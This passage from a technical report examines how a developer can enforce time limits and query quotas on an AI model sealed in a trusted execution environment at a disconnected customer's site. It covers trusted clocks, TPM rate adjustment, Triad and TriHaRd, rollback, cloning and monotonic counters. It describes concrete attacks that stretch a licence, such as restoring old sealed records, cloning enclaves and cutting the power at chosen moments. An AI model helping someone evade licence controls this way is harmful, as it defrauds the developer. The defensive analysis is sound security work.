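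The weak point was delivery, because the replies passed through the operating system. A developer, SunnySun, asked on Intel's support forum whether a malicious operating system could delay them and how to prevent it. Intel's support staff answered that the enclave should compare the nonces, but matching nonces show that both readings came from the same clock, not how long either took to arrive. Hamidy and colleagues also list the service as having no protection against delay. Intel has since removed the service from its Linux software.

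A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security component with a clock that counts milliseconds and never runs backwards. It can sign a clock reading together with a random number from the enclave. The host can't forge the signed reading, but it can delay it.

The TPM standard also allows the machine's owner to adjust the clock's rate, and Bettinger and colleagues report that this can make the clock run as much as 32.5% fast or slow. The clock also stops counting when the machine is off, although it keeps its last value, or one close to it. A bank that ran the machine for eight hours a day could therefore make a 90-day licence last 270 days without tampering with anything.

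The developer must also find out what kind of TPM the machine has. It may be a dedicated chip, part of the machine's firmware, or a software TPM that the host emulates. If the host emulates it, the bank controls the clock completely.

**ARM's secure timer.** ARM's TrustZone, which is common in phones and embedded devices, divides the processor into a normal side and a secure side. The secure side has direct access to its own counter and timer, which an operating system on the normal side can't alter. The counter measures time since power-on, so it too resets after a power loss.

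The guarantee depends on how secure the software on the secure side is. Nasrullah and Anwar count 50 vulnerabilities, seven of them critical, found between 2018 and 2023 in OP-TEE, a widely used open-source system for TrustZone. An attacker who exploits one may take over the clock along with everything else. Nasrullah and Anwar add that every application that needs trusted time has to run on the secure side, which gives an attacker more code to search for flaws.

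### Asking a time server

A time server can supply the date, which most of these clocks can't, and it keeps running when the bank's machine is off. Protocols such as Network Time Security and Roughtime authenticate the replies, so the bank can't forge them, but it can still delay or block them because every packet passes through its network.

The Network Time Protocol (NTP), the usual way of setting clocks over the internet, tries to correct for ordinary delays. The enclave notes the time T1 on its own clock when it sends a request. The server notes its own time when the request arrives, T2, and when it replies, T3. The enclave notes the arrival of the reply, T4, and then calculates how far its clock is from the server's:

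offset = ((T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)) / 2

The formula assumes that the request and the reply took equally long. If the enclave's clock is correct and the bank holds the reply for ten minutes, the calculated offset will be wrong by five minutes, and the enclave will set its clock five minutes slow.

The enclave can limit this error by rejecting slow exchanges. The true time on receipt lies between T3 and T3 plus the round trip, so if the enclave accepts only round trips of under a second, the reading can't be more than a second old. When checking an expiry, the enclave should assume the latest time in that range. But the enclave measures the round trip, T4 − T1, on its own clock, so it can judge whether the server's date is fresh only if that clock is sound. If the host can stop or rewind it, a delay of ten minutes can look like ten milliseconds.

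Some protocols ask several servers for the time over several routes, so that an attacker would have to delay all of them. This doesn't help against the bank's host, because every route passes through it, and Nasrullah and Anwar note that the method fails against such a device.

| Clock | What it measures | What the host can do | Power loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Date | Set any date | Continues on a battery |
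| Timestamp counter under SGX | Duration | Shift it or change its speed during interruptions | Starts again |
| Timestamp counter under TDX, or SEV-SNP with Secure TSC | Duration | Pause the virtual machine, but not hide the pause | Starts again |
| Intel's former service | Duration, in seconds | Delay readings, or reset the clock, which changes the nonce | Continues on a battery |
| TPM | Duration with the power on | Delay readings, or run the clock up to 32.5% slow | Stops, then resumes |
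| ARM secure timer | Duration | Nothing, unless the secure software has a flaw | Starts again |
| Network time server | Date | Delay or block readings | Keeps running elsewhere |

### Limiting what one reading is worth

Most attempts to fix this problem concern SGX, where it is worst. TimeSeal, from 2019, builds on Intel's trusted time service and runs several counting threads in parallel inside the enclave. According to Hamidy and colleagues, this hides which thread is keeping time, so the host doesn't know which one to delay. However, TimeSeal can't work without Intel's service, which Intel has withdrawn from Linux.

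Hamidy and colleagues built T3E on the TPM instead, because most machines already have one. At installation, the enclave gets the date from an outside time authority and pairs it with a signed TPM reading. From then on, it requests new TPM readings and adds the elapsed time to the starting date. It checks each reading's signature and uses random numbers to rule out replays.

Readings arrive slowly. On the three machines Hamidy and colleagues measured, the average wait ranged from 30 to about 400 milliseconds, depending on the TPM and the type of signature. An enclave that needs the time more often has to use each reading more than once, and a host could exploit this by holding back the next reading while the enclave went on using the old one. T3E therefore limits the number of uses:

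maximum uses = average time between TPM readings / average time between uses

Suppose a sealed model checks its licence before every token, produces a token every 25 milliseconds, and gets a TPM reading every 400 milliseconds. Each reading then covers 400/25 = 16 tokens. If the next reading hasn't arrived after 16 tokens, the model stops and waits for it.

Fernandez and colleagues object that a host can delay a single reading indefinitely, so the error in the enclave's time has no upper limit. This is a serious flaw for a service that timestamps documents, but it matters much less for a licence, because after day 90 an honest TPM signs no readings dated before day 90. If the enclave has only one request outstanding at a time, the bank can hold back at most one old reading, which permits 16 tokens however late the bank delivers it.

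The bigger problem is that the TPM's clock rate can be adjusted. If the clock ran 32.5% slow, the 90-day licence would last 133 days, and every reading would still carry a valid signature. Hamidy and colleagues say that T3E may detect unusual intervals between readings and get the date again from the authority, but a disconnected machine can't reach the authority.

They also concede that T3E may not suit applications that seldom need the time, because each reading stays in use for longer. Bettinger and colleagues add that the right limit varies with the program, workload and hardware. If the limit is too low, the model stalls even when nobody is attacking it. T3E also relies partly on users to notice when a delayed clock slows the service, but in the licensing case the user is the bank.

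### Triad: enclaves that share the time

Triad, by Fernandez and colleagues, keeps time with three SGX enclaves on separate machines. Each enclave continuously reads its own timestamp counter and stores the latest time. After an interruption, the stored time may be wrong, so the enclave stops giving out the time and requests it from another enclave in the group. If that enclave has run without interruption, the first enclave uses its reply to reset the clock. If all three stored times are unreliable at once, the enclaves request the time from an outside time authority.

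The authority is slow to reach, but Triad seldom contacted it. A round trip to a public Roughtime server took about 143 milliseconds, whereas members on the same local network could exchange the time in a fraction of a millisecond. In a 500-second test without an attacker, the group took about 300 million readings from its own counters, some 1,700 from other members, and one from the authority. The average error stayed under a millisecond, but the largest was 28 milliseconds.

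Triad also checks the counter's speed. After an interruption, the enclave counts how many simple additions the processor completes in what the counter measures as two milliseconds. If the result differs by more than 5% from the rate it recorded at the start, the enclave shuts down.

Each member must first calibrate its counter against the authority to convert ticks into seconds. It requests a reply from the authority after a set delay, then compares that delay with the ticks it has counted. It can use only uninterrupted measurements, so each lasts less than about 1.6 seconds, whereas NTP measures a clock's drift over periods from 16 seconds to 36 hours.

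### What the 2025 analysis found

Fernandez and colleagues didn't test Triad under attack, and their software is not public. Bettinger and colleagues therefore wrote an open version from the published description. They ran three members and a time authority on one 32-core server with SGX2, and imitated the pattern of interruptions in the original tests. For comparison, they shielded some members so that interruptions came only every few minutes.

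Even without an attack, the clocks kept worse time than ordinary computer clocks. They drifted by about 110 parts per million, and one by 210, while the NTP standard allows 15. Bettinger and colleagues blame the short calibration for the drift. The clocks were available over 98% of the time in a half-hour test and up to 99.9% over eight hours.

They then gave one member a hostile host that delayed part of its calibration traffic by 100 milliseconds, which corrupted the conversion from ticks to seconds. They could use the delay to make the clock lose 91 milliseconds every second, or about five and a half minutes an hour, or to make it gain 113 milliseconds every second. The speed check didn't help because it tests the counter, which was running normally, and not the conversion. The check is very precise. After Bettinger and colleagues had removed two outliers from 10,000 runs, the counts varied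 by about three in 632,000.

Triad never lets a clock go backwards, so a member adopts any time it receives that is later than its own. If the time is earlier, the member keeps its own and adds the smallest possible step. The group therefore follows its fastest clock. When the compromised member's clock ran fast, the honest members jumped forward to its time after interruptions, at first by about 35 milliseconds, and could then pass the error on to others. With enough time, a single compromised machine could move the whole group's clocks arbitrarily far ahead.

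One member's slow clock didn't slow the others. When interruptions were frequent, the compromised member fell up to 150 milliseconds behind but kept returning to the correct time. But the host also controls how often interruptions happen. When Bettinger and colleagues made them rare, the slow member rarely had to consult the others, and it kept falling behind.

A bank trying to stretch its licence would want a slow clock. At the measured rate, a 90-day licence would last 99 days. Bettinger and colleagues stress the spread of fast clocks, which is surely the worse result for most uses. For licences, a fast clock would matter if several customers shared a group, because one customer could make the others' licences expire early.

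### TriHaRd's changes

*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2026) redesigns the protocol to remove these weaknesses. Each member calibrates over a longer period, for example 100 seconds, and then makes only small corrections, as NTP does. Members compare clocks but no longer adopt each other's time, and a member may give out the time only if its clock agrees with the authority and with enough of the other members. The agreement has to be mutual because a host that delays messages could otherwise make a slow clock appear correct to its own enclave.

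Two further changes address what the host can do between comparisons. If 1.5 seconds pass without an interruption, the enclave treats its time as suspect and rechecks it, so the host gains nothing by not interrupting the enclave. The enclave also reacts if the counter jumps forward by more than 100 microseconds during an interruption.

In tests on a single machine without an attacker, the clocks stayed within 50 microseconds of the correct time, and their rate was off by at most about 0.3 parts per million. On separate virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, they stayed within a millisecond, while Triad's drifted by tens of milliseconds and in some runs by seconds. When one of the three members was hostile, its clock stayed within 130 microseconds, whereas under Triad it lost 93 milliseconds every second. The attack also cut the hostile member's availability to 60%, while the honest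 members stayed at 99.98%. When the attackers tried to make the clock run fast, the checks took the compromised member out of service.

The improvement is large, but the tests were fairly undemanding. Bettinger and colleagues ran the attacks only on the single machine, and built the tampering into the enclave's code instead of launching it from a hostile operating system. The Azure machines lacked part of Intel's interruption alert, so the team imitated it there.

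A more basic problem for the bank's developer is that TriHaRd needs an honest majority. A group of three machines can tolerate one hostile host, and a group of five can tolerate two. If all the machines are in the bank's data centre, every host could be hostile, so the guarantee no longer holds. The developer could run most of the group on its own premises, but the enclave would then need a connection to the developer, and a lease from the key broker would do the same job more simply. TriHaRd suits the setting it was designed for, a cloud or marketplace where the machines have different owners.

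### How much error a licence can bear

Most of this research aims for more accuracy than a licence needs. A bank that keeps a model ten minutes past the end of a 90-day licence gains almost nothing. The lease bound from the previous section also applies to a whole licence, so a 90-day licence lasts 90/(1 − r) days if the clock runs slow by a fraction r.

| Error in the enclave's clock | When the 90-day licence ends |
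|---|---|
| 15 parts per million slow (the NTP tolerance) | 2 minutes late |
| 110 parts per million slow (the size of Triad's drift without an attack) | 14 minutes late |
| Loses 5 minutes a day (a cheap quartz clock with no corrections) | 7.5 hours late |
| 9.1% slow (Triad under attack) | 9 days late |
| 32.5% slow (a TPM at its slowest setting) | 43 days late |
| Stopped, or repeatedly set back | Never |

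The developer can allow for clock error if its maximum is known. If a TPM clock can run up to 32.5% slow, a licence set to expire after 61 days on that clock will end within about 90 real days. An honest bank whose clock ran at the right speed would lose the model a month early. As with leases, no allowance is enough if the host can stop the clock.

The clock is a manageable problem for a connected bank if the model runs in a confidential virtual machine with a protected counter. Each time the enclave starts, it gets the date from the developer's server, rejects the reply if the round trip took too long, and otherwise counts forward from that date. The clock should drift by a few seconds a day at most.

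A restart is much harder to deal with if the bank has disconnected. The protected counter starts over, and a TPM doesn't count the time the machine was off. Intel's battery-powered clock would keep running, but it isn't available on new servers. The enclave has only the last time it saved to a disk that the bank owns.

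## How does restoring old saved state undo an expiry?

When a disconnected enclave restarts, it relies on a small sealed record of the time used, which it reads from the bank's disk. In a rollback attack, the bank replaces the latest record with an earlier copy, such as "10 days used". The enclave then resumes from day 10, however long the model has been running.

### What a seal proves

When the enclave seals a record, it adds an authentication tag, a short code computed from the sealing key and every byte of the record. It checks the tag when it reads the record back, and the check fails if the bank has changed "10" to "5".

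The check uses only the key and the record, and neither changes with time, so the tag on the day-10 record is still valid on day 80. The tag proves that this enclave wrote exactly these bytes, but not that they are the latest it wrote. Fortanix, which makes software for writing SGX programs, warns in its documentation that a storage service may return something other than the latest sealed record.

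Neither a date nor a hash reliably exposes an old record. A date inside the record shows when the enclave wrote it, but not what the date is now. If the enclave keeps a hash of its latest record in protected memory, it can detect an old copy while it runs. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) points out that this memory is lost when the enclave stops. If the enclave saves the hash to disk, the bank can restore an old hash along with the old record.

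Random numbers stop the bank from replaying old lease grants, but they can't stop it from restoring old saved state. The broker can put the enclave's latest random number into its reply, whereas a file on disk can't contain a number that the enclave generated after writing it. *Memoir*, by Parno, Lorch and colleagues, distinguishes a replay, which repeats an old message to a program that still has its memory, from a rollback, which returns the program's own memory to an earlier point.

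A program has state continuity if, after any interruption, it always resumes in the state it was in before. According to *Chimera* (2026), TEEs still don't guarantee this. Intel's staff confirmed on the company's support forum that the processor doesn't directly protect SGX sealed data against rollback (Sam5, *SGX enclaves*). Confidential virtual machines have the same gap. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers move unmodified programs into them expecting full protection, but the hardware protects only what is in memory.

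### Rolling back days and queries

Suppose the enclave adds up its running time and saves the total once a day. On day 10 the bank copies the disk. An honest bank would never restore that copy, so the total would reach 90 days and the model would stop.

A dishonest bank lets the model run until it stops on day 90, then restores the copy and restarts. The enclave reads "10 days used" and allows another 80 days. After k restores the bank has had 90 + 80k days of use, so five restores give it 490 days. If the bank instead restores the copy every week, the recorded total never exceeds 17 days, so the model never reaches its 90-day limit.

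Saving the total every minute wouldn't help, because the bank would still have the day-10 copy. Deleting the sealed weights key from the disk when the licence expires wouldn't help either, because the copy also contains the key.

A quota fails in the same way. Suppose the licence allows one million queries and the first record reads "0 used". The bank copies this record, uses the million queries, and restores the copy. The enclave allows another million after each restore, so n restores give the bank (n + 1) million queries.

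*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the attack with an enclave that stores a bank account's balance. The account starts with 300, and its owner pays out 100 and then 200. The attacker then restarts the enclave with the first saved record, which resets the balance to 300 and lets the account pay out money it no longer has.

Chu and colleagues give a similar example, a program that allows ten guesses at a PIN. The program writes the new count to disk before it checks each guess. If it checked first, an attacker could get an uncounted guess without restoring an old record, by cutting the power before the count was saved. A sealed model should likewise record each query before it releases the answer. If it saved its count only after every 1,000 queries, a well-timed power cut would erase up to 999 queries from the count.

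### Running two copies at once

The bank can also get extra queries without an old record, by cloning the enclave. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) explains that SGX doesn't limit how many instances of a program a host can start. All instances on one processor derive the same sealing key, so each can open the same licence record and the same sealed weights key. This works even though the bank can't copy a running enclave's memory or open its sealed files on another machine.

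Suppose the record reads "0 used" and the bank starts instances A and B before either has answered a query. Both read the record, and each then answers a million queries. Even a perfect freshness check at start-up would miss this, because the record was current when each instance read it.

Cloning works only if the instances run at the same time. *No Forking Way* (Briongos and Soriente, 2023) models this as two clones that start from the same state and then receive different inputs. If B started only after A had saved "1,000,000 used", and the bank couldn't roll that record back, B would refuse to serve. To catch clones, the enclave has to compare its count with something shared both when it starts and while it runs.

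The bank can also let clone B use up the million queries, shut B down, and carry on with A, which still has its whole quota. Fernandez, Brito and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* that a fork used like this amounts to a rollback.

Briongos and colleagues examined 72 SGX applications and judged 14 of them vulnerable to cloning. Three of the 14 already used a monotonic counter, a protected number that can only go up, to stop rollbacks. Seven of the 14 saved no state, so they had nothing to roll back.

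They also devised an attack on a proposed counter-based repair to BI-SGX, a system for computing on private data. In the repair, an instance raises the counter, reads it, and seals its data with that value. If the counter is at 7, the host can let the first instance raise it to 8, then pause that instance until a second has raised it to 9. Both instances then read 9 and seal different data under the same number. Either record will pass the check later, so the host can choose which to present.

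The survey included seven machine-learning systems, and none was vulnerable to cloning. This is only mildly reassuring for the developer, because Briongos and colleagues counted an application as vulnerable only if an attacker would gain something by forking its state. A program that just runs a model may have no such state, but one that also enforces a query quota would.

Cloning is less of a problem for a time limit. If A and B both start at "10 days used" and their clocks keep counting through pauses, both will stop 80 days later, so the bank gets two copies of the model but no extra days. Each copy of a large model also needs its own GPU memory, so the hardware may limit the number of clones even though SGX doesn't.

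A server could stop cloning by allowing only one instance at a time, but Fernandez and colleagues explain why checking only at start-up isn't enough. If the server checks whether the old instance is still running and gets no reply, the instance may have crashed, or the host may have paused it or held back its reply. Approving a new instance could leave two running, but waiting for a reply would lock the customer out permanently if the old one had crashed. They therefore give each instance a lease of a few seconds, which the enclave checks every second and before any system call that could reveal its state to the outside.

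A disconnected enclave can't check with a server, so it has to detect clones itself. Briongos and Soriente built CloneBuster, which detects them by timing the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs on the same processor share. Each instance keeps filling the same part of the cache and measures how quickly it can read its data back. A clone pushes that data out, which slows the reads. In their tests, CloneBuster scored up to 0.999 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed clones and false alarms, and it slowed the application by at most 4%. They designed it for SGX enclaves, so a developer whose model runs in a confidential virtual machine with GPUs would have to adapt it and test it again.

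### Why a rollback looks like an honest restore

Honest customers also restore old data. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) points out that administrators routinely do this after data corruption, a faulty update or a configuration mistake.

If the bank's disk fails on day 40 and the bank restores the previous night's backup, the enclave receives a genuine but outdated record, "39 days used". It also receives a genuine but outdated record if the bank cheats by restoring the day-10 copy. The two cases differ only in the bank's intention and what happened to the newer record, and the file has no information about either.

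An enclave that has just restarted without a connection doesn't have the current date, so it can't flag a record of "10 days used" as suspicious, even on day 80. Chu and colleagues call restoring old state in this situation an offline rollback attack and conclude that the restarted program can't distinguish it from an ordinary crash. The bank also controls the power supply, so it can cause a crash whenever it needs one.

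To detect a rollback, the enclave needs evidence stored outside the disk, where the bank can't restore an older version. This could be a monotonic counter in the hardware or a record on other machines. The evidence can show only that a newer record once existed, not why it is missing.

### Which records need protection

Only data whose old version would give the bank more permission needs this protection.

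| Saved data | What the bank gains by restoring an old copy |
|---|---|
| Time used, or the latest date seen | More days |
| Queries or tokens used | More queries |
| Latest revocation list seen | A revoked licence that looks valid again |
| Lowest permitted software version | The use of a retired enclave program, including its flaws |

The software version matters because the bank keeps old programs as well as old records. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes software rollback, in which an attacker reinstalls an outdated enclave program to access data sealed under that version. On SGX, a developer can seal data so that only the identical program can open it, or so that any of the developer's programs on that processor can. The old program can open the weights key it sealed itself under either option, and under the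 second it can also open files sealed by newer versions.

Every version of the program should compare its version number with a saved minimum and refuse to run if its number is lower. The bank can defeat this check by restoring an earlier minimum, so the minimum needs protection too.

The encrypted weights are by far the largest files, but they don't need protection against rollback because an old copy is identical to the current one. The same is true of the sealed weights key, the developer's public key and the signed licence terms, as long as none of them changes. If the developer replaces the weights to correct a dangerous fault, the enclave also has to save the lowest permitted version. The bank's chat histories and settings may be valuable to the bank, but restoring old ones doesn't extend the licence.

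Only a few numbers remain, including the serial number of the latest revocation list. Burke and colleagues describe earlier systems that handle much larger collections of data by hashing every item, combining the hashes into one, and signing that hash together with the current value of a counter. Most of the data can then stay on an untrusted disk, and only the counter has to be out of the attacker's reach.

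### Detection and resistance

Chu and colleagues define a rollback attack as one that makes disk reads reflect only a prefix of the earlier operations, meaning everything up to some point and nothing after it. They then define two levels of protection:

- An application is **rollback-detecting** if it always detects such an attack. It never runs on old data, but it may have lost the current data and be unable to continue.
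- An application is **rollback-resistant** if, after an attack, it always recovers to a state it could have recovered to without the attack. It therefore gets back enough of its data to keep working.

As they put it, detection "transforms rollback attacks into denial-of-service attacks". That is of limited use to a company that rents cloud servers, because a hostile operator can still shut its application down. It suits the developer of a sealed model much better. If a bank restores an old record, the model refuses to run, which is roughly what the developer wanted on day 90.

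The honest bank with the failed disk gets the same refusal. A power cut can cause it even when the disk works, as Parno and colleagues show with an enclave that raises a counter each time it saves its state. Suppose the counter and the latest record both stand at 40. The enclave raises the counter to 41, and the power fails before record 41 reaches the disk. After the restart, the enclave finds record 40 with the counter at 41 and treats the record as a rollback. The counter can't go down, so no record the bank has will ever match it, and the bank loses the rest of the 90 days it paid for.

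If the developer let the enclave accept slightly old records, a dishonest bank would use all of that slack. Suppose the enclave saves once a day and accepts either of its last two records. The bank can restart it every day from the older one, and the recorded total then rises by only one day for every two days of use. A 90-day licence would last about 180 days. Accepting any of the last k records makes the licence last about k times as long.

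Memoir, a system by Parno and colleagues, lets an enclave recover from a crash without giving an attacker anything useful. It keeps a short summary of all past requests in protected memory. After a crash, the enclave may start from the older record, but it then accepts only the request it received the last time it started from there. In the licensing case, a bank that rolled back one query could only ask the same question again. Memoir requires programs to behave identically every time, so that a repeated request reveals nothing new. A language model often varies its wording, but a second version of an answer the bank already has would do the developer little harm. The summary still has to be stored where the bank can't roll it back.

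Memoir doesn't help if the bank has lost the newest records. The bank can reduce that risk by mirroring its disks, but if the records are still lost, someone has to authorise a restore. Rebound, a system built by Burke and colleagues, permits rollbacks under a set policy and records each one in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. They tested it on software releases, where a company's own administrators request the rollback. For a sealed model, the approval would have to come from the developer, perhaps as a signed file that someone carries to an air-gapped site. The enclave must also record that it has used the approval, and protect that record against rollback, or the bank could reuse the approval.

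The developer can restore a time limit fairly easily by issuing a new licence. If the disk fails on day 40, the developer can check its own calendar and replace the old licence with one for the remaining 50 days, whether or not the bank is telling the truth about the disk. With a quota, the developer may not know how many queries the bank has used, in which case it has to choose between trusting the bank's figure and making an honest customer pay for queries it never got.

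## What do monotonic counters provide, and why did Intel withdraw its own?

A monotonic counter can only go up, and its value is kept in a chip's protected memory, so the bank can't bring back an old value by restoring its disk, restarting the machine or cutting the power. The enclave uses the counter to identify the latest licence record, which can itself stay on the bank's disk.

### Matching the record to the counter

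When the bank activates the model, the enclave creates a counter and seals a first licence record that contains the counter's value. Each time it saves a new record, it takes two steps:

1. It raises the counter, say from 40 to 41, and waits for the chip to confirm the new value.
2. It seals a record that contains the number 41 and writes it to the disk.

After a restart, the enclave reads the counter, opens the record, and serves the model only if the number in the record matches the counter. If the bank has restored the day-10 record, which contains the number 10, the enclave compares it with the counter's value of 41 and refuses to run. The bank can't change the 10 without breaking the seal. It may be able to raise the counter, but then even its newest record would stop working.

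The bank could also delete the record. If the enclave treated a missing record as a first activation, it would create a new counter and start another 90 days. The developer can prevent this by having the enclave seal the weights key inside the licence record. Deleting the record then deletes the key, and any older copy of the key is in a record whose number no longer matches the counter.

The counter shows that "39 days used" is the latest record, but it doesn't measure time. If the bank switches the machine off for a month, the counter and the record will still match afterwards, and only a clock can show that a month has passed.

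### What a power cut does to the two steps

Raising the counter first means that a power cut before the enclave writes the new record permanently locks out an honest bank.

Writing the record first avoids this. A power cut between the steps then leaves record 41 on the disk and the counter at 40. The enclave can resume if it accepts a record one ahead of the counter, but a dishonest bank can exploit that tolerance.

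Suppose the licence caps the number of tokens, and the counter and the latest record both stand at 40. The bank submits a short query that uses 10 tokens. The enclave writes a record 41 that adds 10 tokens to the total, and the bank copies this record and cuts the power before the counter rises. The bank then restarts the enclave from record 40 and submits a query that uses 10,000 tokens. The enclave writes a different record 41, raises the counter to 41, and releases the long answer. The bank restarts the enclave again, this time with the first record 41. Its number matches the counter, so the enclave accepts it, and the total omits 9,990 tokens. The bank can repeat this as often as it likes.

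Strackx and Piessens (2016), in *Ariadne*, list three things that an enclave needs if it is to survive crashes safely:

- An attacker can't pass off an old state as the current one.
- Once the enclave has accepted an input, it either continues with that input or never advances.
- A loss of power never leaves the enclave permanently unable to resume.

Raising the counter before writing the record breaks the last requirement. Writing the record first, in the simple form above, breaks the second requirement, because the bank replaced the short query with a long one.

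The enclave can fix this by saving its record and raising the counter once at every start, before it takes any queries. In the example, the counter would already be at 41 when the bank submitted the long query, so that query would produce record 42 and the leftover record from the short query would be out of date. The enclave also has to hold back each answer until the counter has risen, or a power cut would leave the bank with an answer that no valid record includes. With these rules, an honest bank loses at most the query that the power cut interrupted.

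### How Memoir and Ariadne handle crashes

Memoir lets an enclave repeat only its last request after a crash, so the bank could rerun the short query but not replace it with the long one. Its basic version writes to protected memory once per request. The hardware of the time couldn't sustain frequent writes, so Memoir also has a version that writes less often.

A companion report, *Memoir—Formal Specs and Correctness Proofs* (Douceur, Lorch and colleagues, 2011), gives a computer-checked formal proof of the design, with 74 named theorems and 5,816 steps. The proof covers safety (Memoir never resumes from a state it shouldn't) but not liveness (Memoir can always resume). The developer of a sealed model cares most about safety, while the bank cares about liveness.

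Ariadne changes only a single bit of protected memory per save, which Strackx and Piessens describe as the theoretical minimum. If no bit changed, nothing in that memory would distinguish the new state from the old one. An ordinary binary counter often changes more than one bit. Going from 3 to 4, for example, changes all three bits, from 011 to 100. Changing fewer bits matters most in cheap devices, whose memory wears out quickly. Ariadne can run on SGX processors too, but it still needs to store its bits where the host can't reset them.

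### How Intel supplied counters to enclaves

Intel once provided monotonic counters to enclaves through SGX Platform Services, which also gave them a battery-powered clock. Cen and Zhang describe one use for the counters, limiting how often a customer may play a film, which is close to a query quota. Intel's development kit included a sample program, SealedData, that enforced a limit on the number of uses. When a user named Sam5 asked on Intel's forum how to stop rollbacks, a member of staff recommended these counters.

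The counters depended on the Converged Security and Management Engine (CSME), a small computer in the chipset that runs its own firmware. It had little protected storage, and many enclaves might want counters. Intel therefore kept the counters in a database outside the engine and stored only one hash of the whole database inside it. A special Intel enclave managed the database. To raise a counter, this enclave:

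1. read the counter's entry and the chain of hashes that linked it to the rest of the database,
2. recomputed the overall hash and compared it with the one in the engine,
3. raised the entry, computed the new overall hash, and sent it to the engine.

If the bank restored an old copy of the database, the copy's hash wouldn't match the engine's. Each counter also had a unique identifier and an access rule based on the enclave's signing key or measurement, so another developer's program couldn't raise the counter.

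If the database became corrupt, or the Intel enclave lost its pairing with the engine, the service started a new database and all existing counters were lost. Cen and Zhang tell developers to prepare for this. A licensing enclave has to treat a lost counter as the end of the licence, because otherwise the bank could corrupt the database on purpose to start the licence again. A bank whose disk was damaged by accident would therefore also have to ask the developer for a new licence.

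### Were the counters too slow?

Researchers criticized the counters as slow and quick to wear out. In *Trust Management as a Service*, Gregor, Ozga and colleagues (2020) managed only 13 increments a second on an SGX counter, and they cite earlier measurements of 4 and 17. Matetic and colleagues, who built ROTE to replace these counters with a group of servers, found that each increment took 80 to 250 milliseconds and each read took 60 to 140. They put the counter's life at about 1.05 million increments, which a program making 13 a second would use up in about 22 hours.

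These figures rule out incrementing the counter for every token. The model in the earlier clock example produced a token every 25 milliseconds, so waiting for the counter each time would cut its speed by about two thirds. Incrementing it for every query is possible, but a licence for one million queries would use up nearly the counter's whole life.

A licence needs far fewer counter increases if the enclave records use in advance. Before it answers the first query, it saves "1,000 used", and it saves again only when it has answered 1,000. A quota of a million queries then needs 1,000 increases. After a crash, the bank loses whatever remained of the current block, which is at most 0.1% of its quota. The same method works for a time limit. If the enclave records each hour before it begins, a 90-day licence needs 2,160 increases, and the bank loses less than an hour in a crash. If the enclave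 recorded each hour only after it ended, the bank could erase that hour from the record by cutting the power. Slow counters are therefore not a real problem for a sealed model, although they are for a database that must protect every change.

PALÆMON, a system by Gregor and colleagues, avoids most of the counter increases in another way. It manages keys and records the latest state of other enclaves' files. One of its original users, a company that sold machine-learning software, wanted to limit how many models a customer could produce with the software. Much like the bank, the customer at first ran the software on its own air-gapped computers and could have exceeded the limit by restoring an earlier state.

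PALÆMON compares a hardware counter, c, with a version number, v, in its encrypted database. It raises the counter only when it starts:

1. At the start, it checks that v = c, and exits if they differ.
2. It raises c by one and checks that c is now exactly v + 1.
3. While it runs, it updates the database freely and leaves the counter alone.
4. When it shuts down properly, it raises v by one, so the numbers match again.

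The check in step 2 also detects clones. If two instances start from v = 7, one raises the counter to 8 and the other to 9, and any instance that reads 9 exits. If the host pauses the first instance until the second has raised the counter, both read 9 and exit.

Because the database needs no new counter value for each change, applications that keep their own counts in protected files can update them about 100,000 times as fast as they could increment Intel's counters. But after a crash, v is permanently behind c, so PALÆMON won't restart. Gregor and colleagues deliberately treat every crash as an attack, and assume a well-run data centre with backup power and a second instance ready to take over. An air-gapped bank may have neither, so one power cut could end its licence. Recording use in blocks of 1,000 queries is slower, but an honest customer loses much less after a crash.

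### How and why Intel withdrew the service

Intel removed the counters from its Linux software in version 2.8 of the SGX development kit, according to its release notes (Intel, 2026). That version dropped the file that declared the counter and clock functions, along with the library behind them. A customer on Intel's forum also gives version 2.8. Intel's support article, *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces*, gives version 2.9, but the release notes for 2.9 list only bug fixes and a response to a security flaw. The removal came in 2019 or 2020, judging by the catalogue numbers of the flaws that neighbouring versions fixed.

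The counters also depended on a separate program, the iCLS client. When Yi asked about it on the forum, Intel's staff replied that the company wasn't distributing it for Linux "due to multiple factors".

Intel's customer support gave the clearest explanation for the withdrawal, in a thread started by Jangid__Mohit_Kumar. Most of the market for SGX was in servers, which almost never contained the CSME, so Intel decided to drop the service everywhere. When the customer asked, the support representative confirmed that this was a commercial decision and not a response to security problems.

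The same representative gave SunnySun another reason, which applied only to Linux. Computer manufacturers had to accept a licence to support the service. They could do this for Windows because they installed it at the factory, but customers usually installed Linux themselves.

The two reasons are compatible. The lack of server hardware explains why Intel had little interest in the service, and the licence explains why Linux lost it before Windows did. But both reasons come from one person on a support forum, and he wasn't entirely consistent. He told Jangid__Mohit_Kumar that Intel no longer supported the service on any platform, but two support articles that Intel reviewed in August 2021 say it is supported on Windows 10.

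In March 2026, Intel (2026) repeated its plan to also stop updating the Windows versions of the SGX development kit and platform software by the end of the year. Restoring the missing library would not be enough to revive the old service on Linux. According to Cen and Zhang, Intel's counter enclave needed an attestation scheme called EPID to obtain its certificate, and Intel removed EPID from the Linux kit in version 2.28.

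The withdrawal had little effect on developers of large sealed models, because these models need data-centre GPUs and most of the machines that hold them never had the service. Some servers did have it, such as the Dell PowerEdge R330, a small server on which Gregor and colleagues took their measurements. The withdrawal leaves SGX enclaves on current servers without a built-in counter from Intel.

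In place of the counters, Intel's support staff suggested getting the time from a trusted server over an encrypted connection, and they quoted a suggestion that this could also replace a counter. This works for a licence that ends on a fixed date, because a connected enclave can check the date without a saved total. But a time server doesn't keep track of which record an enclave saved last. If the server reports day 80 and the record is from day 10, the bank may have restored an old copy or switched the machine off for 70 days. To enforce a quota, the enclave needs something that keeps track of its latest record.

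### TPMs and replay-protected flash

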